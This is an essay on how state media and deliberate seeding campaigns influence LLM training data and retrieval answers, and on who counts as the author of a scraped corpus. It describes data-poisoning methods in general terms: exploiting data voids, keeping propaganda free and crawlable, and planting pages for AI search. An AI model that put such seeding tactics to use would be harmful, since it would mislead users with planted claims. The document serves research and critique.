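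Independent public broadcasters supplied about one in 450 English pages in the whole crawl in 2013 and one in 7,500 in 2025, calculated from the dataset's percentages. Their owners have good reasons to stop AI companies from collecting their pages, including wanting payment. Many state outlets need payment less, because a government funds them and wants as many people as possible to see their work. Waight and colleagues suggest that this is why they often have no paywall.

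The effect on a finished model is probably smaller than the jump to 93% suggests. Developers often combine many years of crawls, so older BBC articles can stay in the corpus, and the gap mainly affects coverage of recent events. The dataset also leaves out privately owned newspapers and news agencies, which publish much of the world's independent reporting.

The rise depends little on the choice to apply 2025 labels to every earlier year. It is nearly as steep with the 2022 labels, and because the labels are fixed, any change over time must come from the number of pages rather than from new ratings. The 2025 labels do misclassify Voice of America in earlier years, since State Media Monitor, the database that supplied the labels, rated its parent agency independent until 2025.

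Sometimes one side of a dispute has published much less than the other. Li and colleagues compared 215,984 English articles from Russian state media with 4,066 from Ukrainian state media. They sorted the articles' claims into 1,476 topics, more than 1,100 of which only the Russian outlets covered. Both covered Crimea, but a Russian article might say that the peninsula "rejoined" Russia and a Ukrainian one that Russia "annexed" it. In a real corpus, other English-language news fills much of this gap, but in a smaller language there may be little other coverage.

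### State media in smaller languages

Li and colleagues found that state media accounts for 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb2, compared with about 0.2% of English pages in the latest crawls. The Uyghur share is high because the corpus contains so little other Uyghur text. Roughly 30,000 of its 166,000 or so Uyghur pages come from state media, a number that would be a negligible fraction of the English pages in a single monthly crawl.

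The Uyghur figure does not show which government benefits. The dataset labels 58.5% of the state media pages as controlled and none as independent, which leaves the rest without a clear rating. The controlled group may include Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster that has long published in Uyghur and often criticises Beijing. The database now puts Radio Free Asia in the same category as Xinhua, China's state news agency.

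A high share of state media doesn't necessarily mean government control. State media makes up 6.8% of Māori pages and 6.4% of Scottish Gaelic pages, but all of it comes from independent public broadcasters.

Li and colleagues found that state media supplies only 0.2% of the Chinese pages, far less than the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues matched in CulturaX. The two studies used different corpora and different methods. Li and colleagues identified pages by web address, so they would miss an official passage on a machinery company's website. Their figures for other languages may also understate the spread of state-written text.

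### State media as search results

The same articles can affect answers through retrieval. Li and colleagues tested this with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, asked in the languages of the countries that claim them. Four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, had to choose which country each territory belonged to. The researchers compared answers given without retrieval, with retrieved Wikipedia articles, and with retrieved state media.

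The researchers treated Wikipedia's answer as correct, so it is unsurprising that retrieving from Wikipedia improved accuracy in seven of eight combinations of model and search method. Retrieving from state media reduced accuracy in eight of 16 combinations and improved it in two.

The models' answers diverged most when each question retrieved only English articles from the country whose language it was in, so that a question in Russian retrieved Russia's English-language news. In this setup, the accuracy gap between the language of the country in control and those of its rivals exceeded 100% in relative terms for Llama and Cohere's Command-R. English articles had a larger effect than articles in the countries' own languages. This may be because governments write more polemically for foreigners or because the models rely more readily on English text, and the experiment doesn't separate these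 explanations.

When the search drew on state media from all the claimants, every model gave more consistent answers across languages, but accuracy was lower than in any other condition.

The experiment used models from 2024 and a search tool that could return only state media. A real search tool would usually return Wikipedia and independent news as well. The experiment is most relevant to data voids and to languages in which one government publishes most of the news.

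### Influence without intent

Waight and colleagues believe that the influence so far has been "indirect and unintentional". The dates support this, at least for the older text, since an official who scripted a newspaper article in 2012, a decade before ChatGPT existed, was trying to influence newspaper readers. But researchers still dispute whether the operators of the Pravda network wrote for models, for search engines or for their funders.

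In a smaller study of public health information, Waight and colleagues examined 41 different vaccine schedules from more than 59 countries. The results suggest that institutions other than authoritarian governments can also influence models, especially in a language that few other countries use.

They expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot of text, words its main ideas consistently, and uses a language that is scarce in training data and largely confined to one country. The condition about consistent wording seems to conflict with experiments by Slocum and colleagues, in which varied documents planted a false fact better than paraphrases did. The findings may be compatible, because repeated wording helps a model recite a phrase, while varied contexts help it apply the idea elsewhere. A government whose slogans appear in news, company pages and school essays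 provides both repeated wording and varied contexts without planning to.

A seeding campaign has to create those conditions from nothing, but a state with a controlled press already has them. Waight and colleagues worry that governments will now deliberately exploit this. To do so, a ministry could keep its news free to read, allow every crawler, and publish more in languages with little other text. Its intent would be very hard to prove, because a government that only wanted more human readers would do the same things.

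## Whether planted text gives the corpus an author

On the authorless view, nobody wrote a scraped corpus, or chose its contents, to determine how a model behaves. The Social Design Agency's plan to edit articles for AI platforms is a counterexample, but state-scripted news is not, because officials wrote it for newspaper readers. A few pages written for models, in a corpus of billions, might refute the view entirely or hardly at all, depending on how the view is stated.

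### Web text as found material

Hardly anyone has defended the authorless view at length. It is mostly implicit in the words AI researchers use for their data. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, said that models could learn tasks from "naturally occurring demonstrations" on the web. One example was a report that quoted a Canadian politician's French and then translated it. The reporter presumably wanted English readers to understand the quotation, but a model could learn something about translation from it. "Naturally occurring" meant that nobody had produced the text to teach models, unlike datasets that researchers labelled by hand.

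The view that the corpus has no author is older than GPT-2. Pereira (2009), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, summarised an argument he had made with two colleagues that researchers should stop trying to "author extremely elegant theories" and rely on data instead. In a 2024 talk, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever compared data to fossil fuel. The Decoder took this as a point about scarcity, since there is only one internet. But in CEOInterviews' transcript, *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*, he adds in passing that the data "was like created somehow and now we use it", which sums up the authorless view rather well.

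This vocabulary can also make selection easy to overlook. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) contrasts "web data" with "curated corpora" such as collections of books, and reports that web data alone can train better models. But that web data had been strictly filtered and deduplicated. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports that the "raw" version performed poorly, so RefinedWeb's result was partly due to curation by software. For the more recent *CuraWeb* (2026), removing exact copies cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and blocking spam and adult sites cut them to 39.1 billion, all before any selection for quality.

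Scholars who study data had objected to the word "raw" years earlier. Gitelman and Jackson (2013), in *Raw Data Is an Oxymoron*, present data as a cultural resource rather than a natural one. A review published by LSE (2013) explains that people have to imagine something as data before they can use it, so the data contain their assumptions.

*Multimodal datasets* (2021), a study of image and caption collections, criticises the idea that a large enough dataset needs no careful selection because correct captions will average out the wrong ones. Seeding gives another reason to doubt this, since planted claims all err in the same direction and don't cancel out as random mistakes may. Collecting more of them makes the error worse.

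Rogers (2021), in *Changing the World by Changing the Data*, makes the fullest case against treating a corpus as neutral. A reviewer of her paper had argued that training sets were now so large that they were "the entire data universe". Rogers replied that anything less than all human speech and writing is a sample, and that the web is an unrepresentative one. Some people have less access to technology, and platforms such as Facebook keep enormous amounts of conversation behind a login. Common Crawl does not even contain the whole public web. Its main crawl engineer told Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, that the common claim that it does was "absolutely not true". Mozilla's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI* adds that most of its pages are in English.

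Rogers concludes that even using whatever text is easiest to get is "an act of curation". She accepts one argument for leaving a corpus alone, that a researcher studying how people really write should not tidy up their writing. But the researcher then has to know whose writing it is. GPT-2's training text came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, so Rogers considers it a fair sample of those users' outlook but a poor sample of everyone's.

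These critics were mainly concerned with bias and with who is missing from the data. Their arguments show that a corpus reflects people's choices, but not that anyone wrote the text for a model.

### What seeding refutes

None of these writers breaks the authorless view into parts, but it combines three claims that can be true or false independently:

- Nobody wrote any of the text for a model.
- Nobody chose the corpus as a whole.
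- Nobody controls the behaviour that results.

Seeding refutes the claim about writing wherever there is good evidence of intent. The SDA's planning document is such evidence, as is a marketing firm's statement that it builds articles for AI engines to cite. The Pravda network is a weaker example because its operators' aims are still disputed.

A page written for models disproves the claim about a particular corpus only if the page is in that corpus. Nobody knows whether any corpus contains a page from the SDA's German encyclopedia, because reporters never identified the site. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern may be a better example. In a post quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Gwern, why should you write?* (2024), he wrote that he would pay to have his website in training corpora. He also uploads code with extensive documentation so that models will suit his needs better. He mentions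 that models can imitate his style and recognise his anonymous comments, which suggests that they have trained on a good deal of his writing.

Most older text surely wasn't written for models, so a defender could fall back on the claim that almost nobody writes for them. That claim is reassuring only if a small amount of planted text has a small effect.

Seeding doesn't let anyone choose the corpus as a whole, since someone who plants 300 pages has no say over the other three billion. *Organize the Web* (2025) describes web corpora as all the pages that meet certain filtering rules, without any inherent structure. A planted page has to meet the same rules as any other page. If anyone chooses the whole corpus, it is the developer who wrote the rules, and that would be true without seeding.

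It is harder to settle whether anyone controls the resulting behaviour, because a campaign's text may make up most of the corpus on one topic even if it is a negligible share of the whole.

### The share of a topic

If a corpus contains *s* planted pages on a topic and *n* other pages, the planted share is *s*/(*s* + *n*). The numbers in this table are invented.

| Topic | Planted pages (*s*) | Other pages (*n*) | Planted share |
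|---|---|---|---|
| A bee parasite reported in one valley | 300 | 30 | 91% |
| The same parasite, if deduplication leaves three planted pages | 3 | 30 | 9% |
| Feeding bees in winter | 300 | 300,000 | 0.1% |

The same 300 pages would make up nearly all the text about the parasite but almost none of the text about winter feeding. For planted pages to make up 91% of the text about winter feeding, 3 million of them would have to survive curation. Measuring planted pages as a share of the whole corpus hides this difference, because in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, 300 pages are roughly one in every 10 million web documents, whatever they are about.

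The middle row shows why counting published pages can mislead when many of them are copies.

A text's influence depends on more than its share of the corpus, though. The blogger Sean Goedecke argues that it depends both on how well the training data represents the text and on whether the text fits the model's overall "personality". In Graf and colleagues' brand experiment, a hundred times more planted text did not double the effect, which also suggests that share and influence are only loosely related.

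The boundary of a topic is also a matter of judgement. Pages that dominate the subject of one valley's bee parasite are a tiny part of everything written about bee parasites. If those pages claimed that the parasite could survive in boiling water, a model might have learned enough biology from other text to treat the claim as implausible. The formula can identify topics on which a campaign has little competition, but it can't predict what a model will say about them.

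The claim that nobody controls the behaviour may therefore be false in a data void. The clearest demonstration is Thomas Germain's hot dog ranking, which worked through retrieval. Nobody has publicly shown the same kind of control through training, by posting a page on the live web and tracing its effect on a finished commercial assistant.

### The defence from control

The best defence of the authorless view is that authorship requires control over the result, and seeders have very little. A novelist can revise or discard a draft, but a seeder who wants to influence training can't see whether the filters kept his page, remove the pages that contradict it, or stop the developer from training the preference away. Someone who writes to a newspaper every day may eventually influence an editorial, but that does not make him its author. By this standard, the SDA intended to shape the corpus but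 had too little control to be its author.

In *Writing For The AIs*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives reasons to expect that writers will have little control over what models believe. He asks whether a good essay in favour of atheism would make future models more likely to be atheists. He expects not, because companies consider religion too sensitive to leave to the training text and will train their models to be neutral. If they didn't, and a model simply averaged the opinions in its corpus, his essay would be "a drop in the ocean". If a future model worked the question out for itself, it could reason far beyond his essay. His essay would matter only if good arguments influenced the model, other text didn't outweigh them, and the model couldn't find better ones itself.

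Alexander chose God as his subject, however, and people have argued about God for thousands of years. A false report about a village that nobody else has mentioned may have no competition. His argument is strong when *n* is large but much weaker when *n* is close to zero. He also considers the possibility that a few people might drown out everyone else in the corpus by publishing thousands of related novels.

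The defence doesn't require a seeder to have more control than ordinary authors have over what they write. Someone who writes a cake recipe can't control how the cake turns out, but she is the author only of the recipe. Similarly, nobody disputes that a seeder is the author of his own page. To count as the author of a model's answers, he would need to predict them reasonably well and be able to revise them. Marketers who write for AI search come closest, but even they can't rely on getting the same answer twice.

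The defence therefore works for the corpus as a whole and for crowded topics, but it replaces the original claim that nobody had tried to determine how the model behaves with the claim that people try but usually fail. The new claim could stop being true if seeders improved their methods or developers weakened their filters.

### Other candidates for the author

The corpus has more obvious candidates for author than seeders. One rival position is that everyone who publishes is an author. The economist Tyler Cowen comes close to this in *If You Are Reading This, AI, Please Be Kind* (2025), which tells anyone who has ever posted on social media that they are a writer and should consider AIs part of their audience. In The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, Gwern instead describes writing as "voting on the future of the shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction whose name has become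 a nickname for AI models nobody fully understands.

This view has much in its favor, since the beekeeper and thousands of people like her probably affect what a model says about hives more than any campaign does. But unlike voters, most people whose writing is in the corpus did not know they were taking part. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the creators of training data have little control over its use and earn little from it. That is a reason to credit them, and perhaps to pay them. It is a poor reason to call them authors, because if everyone is an author, the word no longer distinguishes the beekeeper from the SDA.

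Curators have a stronger claim to authorship because they select the text. Rogers describes decisions about what to include as "essentially choices about designing a world". Bergmanis and colleagues made one such choice when they filtered Russian propaganda. To make their model better at smaller European languages, they also repeated text in some of them up to 2.5 times. For the same reason, they gave all the languages equal exposure at the beginning and end of training, and something closer to their natural proportions in between. Olmo 3's developers likewise picked a blend of topics by predicting how it would affect test results. So some developers do choose a corpus to determine how a model behaves, at least if behaviour includes skill.

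The law may also recognise the curator's work. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) argues that a training dataset can be copyrighted separately from the works in it.

Curators usually set rules for selecting pages rather than picking the pages themselves, and nobody could read billions of documents. *Organize the Web* calls current curation "opaque and uninformed" when developers lack a firm understanding of what their corpora contain. A developer who has never seen a planted comment can hardly have intended the model to repeat it.

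Many people can help select a training set, as they did for GPT-2. Radford and colleagues wanted pages that humans had already filtered, so they collected every outbound link on Reddit with a score of at least three. That gave them 45 million links and, after cleaning, slightly more than 8 million documents. The researchers' rule left the choice of pages to Reddit users, who upvoted links they found interesting, educational or funny and didn't know they were curating a training set.

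Institutions are the remaining candidates for the corpus's author, because they decide what people can publish. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, write that training data "does not simply appear out of thin air" and that people produce it within social and political institutions. In their Nature article, they extend the argument to companies, interest groups and religious denominations, but say that states have the most powerful media institutions. Unlike a seeder or curator, a censor can determine what is missing from the web before a crawler arrives.

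Waight and colleagues compare this influence to data poisoning but note that it "does not necessarily require intent". The influence explains well how a model acquires a slant, but it does not show that anyone authored the model's answers. An official does not write a chatbot's answer just because it contains his phrases, and he does not control the American company that trained the chatbot.

Each rival account is right about part of the process. Writers supply the text, institutions limit what they can say, curators choose from what is left, and developers train the model on it and then modify it further. None of them does the whole job, as a single author would, but curators have the best claim to the corpus as a whole because only they decide what it includes with a model in mind. Seeders can claim only the passages they planted and, in rare cases, a model's answer on a subject that nobody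 else has written about.

### Writers who say what they are doing

Seeding doesn't require deception, although the usual examples involve it. Cowen and Gwern publish under stable names and say openly that they write for models. If authorship depended on deceit, they would not count as authors, even though their intentions are the clearest.

Cowen's motives are similar to a marketer's. In *If you are reading this, AI, please be kind*, the syndicated version of his column, he says he wants to teach models things and persuade them "even a smidgen", because people increasingly ask them questions instead of using Google. He recommends making such text free to read, as propagandists do. He also suggests trying to convince models that you are important, though he admits this is conjecture. Goedecke doubts that being nice to models helps any more than being nice to Google improves a page's ranking.

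Gwern thinks future models may learn mostly from AI-generated text and simulated worlds, so he wants his ideas in the data before then. The American Scholar asks whether early influence would grow with each generation of models or fade. Adam Scholl, an alignment researcher, told the magazine that if later models rely less on human ideas, the influence that remains would be rather "uninspiring". There is no evidence yet to show whether early influence will grow or fade.

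Openness matters for other reasons. It lets readers take a writer's politics into account, as they can with a column they know Cowen wrote but not with the output of the SDA's invented think tank. It also lets developers make an informed decision about whether to include a site such as Gwern's, which they can't do when a site hides its owner.

These benefits often disappear before the text reaches a chatbot's user. Waight and colleagues warn that training can separate information from its source. Someone who gets one of Cowen's opinions from a chatbot without his name knows no more about its origin than someone who gets one of the SDA's. Whether the opinion is well founded matters more to either user than whether its writer admitted to writing with a model in mind.

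Honesty also doesn't settle whether the influence is legitimate. Alexander likes the idea that modelling him might move an AI towards his values, but the idea also gives him "the creeps". He distinguishes basic principles such as freedom and fairness, which allow people to live in different ways, from the more particular values people build on them. A model would probably need the basic principles before it gave his views any weight, and he shouldn't impose the particular values on others.

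Alexander describes an acquaintance, well connected at major AI companies, who planned to train models on hundreds of great works of literature and ethics. Alexander spent half an hour arguing against the plan. The acquaintance intended to go ahead anyway but invited him to recommend books, and Alexander couldn't think of one. Though it involved no deception, the plan would have come much closer to giving a model's values an author than any secret network of websites, because the person choosing the text would also have taken part in the training.

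### A corpus that responds to its use

The French quotations in GPT-2's training text were useful partly because the people who wrote them weren't trying to teach a model French. Text is often better evidence when its writer had no reason to adjust it for the person now using it. GPT-2's corpus included no links created after December 2017, and hardly anyone then had a reason to write for a language model. Writers now know that models will train on their pages, so developers can no longer assume that they wrote without models in mind.

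Rogers's argument is a reason not to idealize the earlier corpora, which were not neutral either. But bias in a corpus is a different problem from people changing what they write to influence it. Rogers gives the example of a "British English" collection drawn only from London, which would misrepresent the rest of the country. A developer could correct that by adding text from Scotland, and people in Scotland wouldn't start writing differently as a result. But if a developer gives extra weight to beekeeping forums because their advice is reliable, and sellers of bee feed find out, the sellers have a reason to post there. The forums then become less reliable because the developer trusted them. The same thing could happen to a corpus built from Reddit links today, since people could vote for pages to get them included.

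Rogers wants developers to document their choices so that users know whose language and values a corpus represents, but seeders can use the same documentation to learn what the filters favour. This may not help them much for now, because Graf and colleagues' simulated attacker gained nothing significant from testing comments against public filters. It could be more useful to people who control a whole page and can rewrite all of it.

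Some responses are harmless or even helpful. Gwern's documentation may make models better at programming for other people too, and the beekeeper might add dates and sources to her page. Other people respond by withholding their writing. Gwern complains that risk-averse writers are "going dark", and many publishers now block AI crawlers. The corpus therefore gains text from people who want to influence models and loses text from people who want to avoid them, and neither group is a random sample of writers.

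Older crawls partly avoid the problem, since most of their text dates from before people had much reason to write for models. But they contain nothing about recent events, where data voids are most common.

Models also influence the people who write the next corpus. Rogers noted in 2021 that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was already producing 4.5 billion words a day, and argued that people learn from a model's language much as they learn from other people's. A chatbot might repeat a planted claim about bees to a hobbyist, who believes it and mentions it on his blog. He is not writing for a model, and a search for the planted text might not find his post, but the claim is on the web because somebody wanted a model to repeat it. As this happens more often, it will become harder to sort text into planted and unplanted passages.

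### Who answers for the output

People often ask who wrote something because they want to know who will stand behind it. Gunkel makes this connection in *AI Signals The Death Of The Author*, where he says that readers look for the person who can "authorize its content". But readers don't always care who that is. An essay in the Athenaeum Review (2025) on the philosopher Michel Foucault's *What Is an Author?* points out that hardly anyone wondered who compiled the short extracts under Google's search results. However, people followed those links to pages that somebody had published, whereas a chatbot's user may read only its answer.

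Srivastava (2025), in *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, argues that generating text on a large scale erodes accountability and obscures both intent and authorship. Even if nobody wrote the corpus, as the authorless view holds, people can still be responsible for what comes out of the model. A supermarket, for example, has to remove contaminated lettuce from its shelves even though it didn't grow the lettuce. Responsibility depends on what people knew and what they could have done about it, and several people can share it.

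On that basis, a seeder is responsible for publishing a falsehood even if no model ever repeats it. If he wanted models to repeat it, he is also responsible when they do. Having little control over the outcome may be a reason not to call him the author of the answer, but it doesn't excuse him. The beekeeper, who gave sound advice to other beekeepers, is not to blame if a model garbles it.

Curators are responsible for what they could reasonably have caught. A developer who trains on a well-known propaganda domain without checking has less of an excuse than one who misses a false comment under a good article. According to Mozilla's report, AI builders often use Common Crawl without the care it needs.

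The company that runs the assistant has the most control over what users read, although it may not have written any of the text the answers draw on. It chooses the model and the search tool, can test the answers, and decides whether to show sources. It therefore has little excuse for repeating a falsehood from a retrieved page a month after somebody reported it. Even when the model learned the falsehood in training, the company can warn users, correct the answer through further training, or give the model a reliable page on the subject.

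States are the hardest case. A ministry that scripts the news is responsible for misleading its own readers, but an official in 2012 could not have foreseen the effect on language models. Officials who do so today can, because Waight and colleagues have published evidence of the effect in Nature.
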